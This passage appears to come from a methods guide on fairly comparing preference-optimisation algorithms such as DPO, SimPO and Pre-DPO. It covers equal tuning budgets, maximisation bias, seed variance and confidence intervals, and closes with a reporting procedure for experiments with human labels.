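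They therefore propose simulating the selection many times. Each repetition resamples every configuration's existing runs, with repeats allowed, and records the highest average across configurations. The spread of these averages shows how much the outcome of tuning depends on chance. But their mean overestimates performance, because each repetition keeps only the highest average. With ten equally good configurations and five runs each, it would be about nine points too high. The main reported score still has to come from runs with new seeds.

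### Equal tuning

Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to try at least the same number of configurations for every method. A method with two settings should therefore get fewer values of each. For example, if a method with one setting is tried with six values, a method with two could be tried with three values of one and two of the other. They also warn that researchers know their own method far better than its competitors, and suggest spending extra effort on the competitors to compensate.

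Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the paper states the tuning budget. In *Pre-DPO*, for example, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) first train a language model with DPO or with SimPO, a variant that has no reference model. They then return to the starting model and train it with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference.

Their search had two stages. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate, tried seven values of β, and then tried four other learning rates with the two best values. This took 15 runs, whereas trying every combination would have taken 35. SimPO has an extra setting, so its first stage had 12 combinations and its full search took 20 runs. The main text describes a slightly smaller search, in which they kept only the best value from the first stage. Searching in stages saves time, but the best β at one learning rate may not be the best at another.

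Pan and colleagues list the values they tried, so readers can see that the search for DPO may have been too narrow. For both models they trained from a base model, the best β was 0.005, the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might have done better. A better-tuned competitor could reduce Pre-DPO's average lead of 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. They also trained ordinary DPO for twice as long on two of the models, to match Pre-DPO's computing time, and Pre-DPO still won. But Pre-DPO still had more tuning, because it benefits from the search for its reference model as well as its own.

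In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of DPO and seven alternatives. They first trained every model on example answers, then applied each method to the same preference data. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates per method. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

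Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined both stages of training and had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages and added a β. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate from about 44% to 87%. Without this tuning, ASFT would have looked only slightly better than the starting model, which won 36% of its comparisons.

After tuning, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons on that task. With 500 test posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these results don't establish a ranking. Results for a three-billion-parameter model on general instructions were also too close to separate the methods clearly.

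One difference remained with larger models. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are *pairwise* methods, whose loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The other four are *pointwise*, with a loss that treats each score separately. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two scores, which for DPO are the log-ratios between the trained and the starting model. DPO's loss and that of the pointwise method APO-Zero are

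$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w-r_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}}=-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l).$$

Raising both scores by the same amount changes APO-Zero's loss but not DPO's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. The number of configurations follows from the values the paper lists.

| Method | Type | Configurations tried | Win rate |
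|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 13.5% |

All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the distinction had no effect on performance, this would happen one time in 70. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. The differences among the pairwise methods are about as large as the margins of error, around two points either way. How a method calculates its scores made no consistent difference.

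The tuning wasn't quite equal, since SimPO had one learning rate on this model and DPO and IPO had three. But this can't explain the result, because maximisation bias favours methods with more attempts, and NCA lost to SimPO despite having five times as many. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best configurations of each method so that one lucky run couldn't decide the order, and the pairwise methods still scored higher on AlpacaEval.

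The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and NCA all did best at the lowest rate tried, so they might have improved at a lower one. The Mistral results are somewhat reassuring, because NCA and ASFT did best there at rates between the lowest and highest tried and still lost to every pairwise method.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity. Answers to some prompts have higher scores on average than answers to others, and a pointwise loss keeps changing these averages even when the model already ranks the answers correctly. The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and neither pointwise nor pairwise methods do well on very hard ones, which would explain why the difference appeared only on tasks of medium difficulty. Whatever the reason, any of the pairwise methods will probably do about as well as the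 others if it is tuned well, at least on a fixed set of preference pairs like these.

### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same method with the same settings can end very differently, because the seed determines the network's initial weights and many of the agent's early actions. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several seeds and report an average with a *confidence interval*. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, a 95% interval would contain the true mean in 95% of cases. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual interval is

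$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in $s$ and is much larger for small $n$. With a standard deviation of 10, the margins are as follows.

| Runs | Margin |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±90 |
| 3 | ±25 |
| 5 | ±12 |
| 10 | ±7 |
| 20 | ±5 |

These margins are for one method. For the difference between two methods with five runs each, the margin is about 15 points. A single run gives no interval, because the spread can't be estimated from one number.

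A single run that fails completely can also greatly lower an average over a few runs. Some researchers report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. They usually pool runs from several tasks, since a quarter of five runs is hardly more than one. This measure is steadier than the ordinary mean, but it can hide failures. An agent that scores 100 in six of eight runs and 0 in the other two has a mean of 75 and an interquartile mean of 100. Someone who can do only one training run with human labels needs to know about the one-in-four chance of failure, so a paper should show the individual runs as well.

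The problem is worse in experiments with people because each run of an online method needs new human labels. Christiano and colleagues did one run per task with human labels. Hejna and Sadigh used five seeds for their simulated robot-arm results, but their main text doesn't give the number of runs for their human results. Suppose one run scores 80 with a simulated teacher and another scores 70 with a person. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, two runs with the same teacher would differ by at least 10 points 48% of the time. This comparison can't show whether the person or the seed caused the difference.

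Repeating the training on one person's labels averages out differences between seeds but not differences between people, because every run reflects the same person's habits. Suppose that both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 10. Ten runs on one person's labels then estimate the average result across people with a standard error of 10.5, compared with 14 for a single run. Using ten people with one run each reduces it to 4.5. Online methods need new labels for each run anyway, so it makes sense to ask a new person each time.

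### A reporting procedure

Researchers who want to compare two preference-based methods could proceed as follows.

1. **Set equal tuning budgets.** Before the comparison, they fix the number of configurations and seeds for each method, and publish the values they will try. Twelve configurations with five seeds would take 120 runs for two methods. They also report how many labels the whole search used, not just the final run.
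2. **Publish a sensitivity curve.** This is a graph of performance against the value of a setting. Patterson and colleagues recommend a range wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at the edge. A user who can't tune may be better off with a method that scores 80 over the whole range than with one that peaks at 90 and drops to 40 nearby.
3. **Use fresh seeds after selection.** The researchers train each winning configuration again, for example with 20 new seeds, and report only these runs as its performance.
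4. **Freeze the settings before collecting human labels.** If people struggle with the procedure, as they did with Hejna and Sadigh's near-identical clips, a small pilot should reveal it. The researchers can then change the settings, repeat the simulated comparison with the new ones, and leave the pilot labels out of the results. Otherwise the human and simulated experiments test different methods.
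5. **Check the final ranking with people.** Each participant teaches one agent with each method, so that differences between participants largely cancel out. With ten participants and 200 labels per agent, this takes 4,000 labels, or about three to six hours in total. If single runs vary by 10 points, the margin for the difference between the methods is still about 10 points, so only a clear lead will show. Other people, who don't know which method trained which agent, then say which of the finished agents they prefer. If their order differs from the one under the true reward, the paper should report both.
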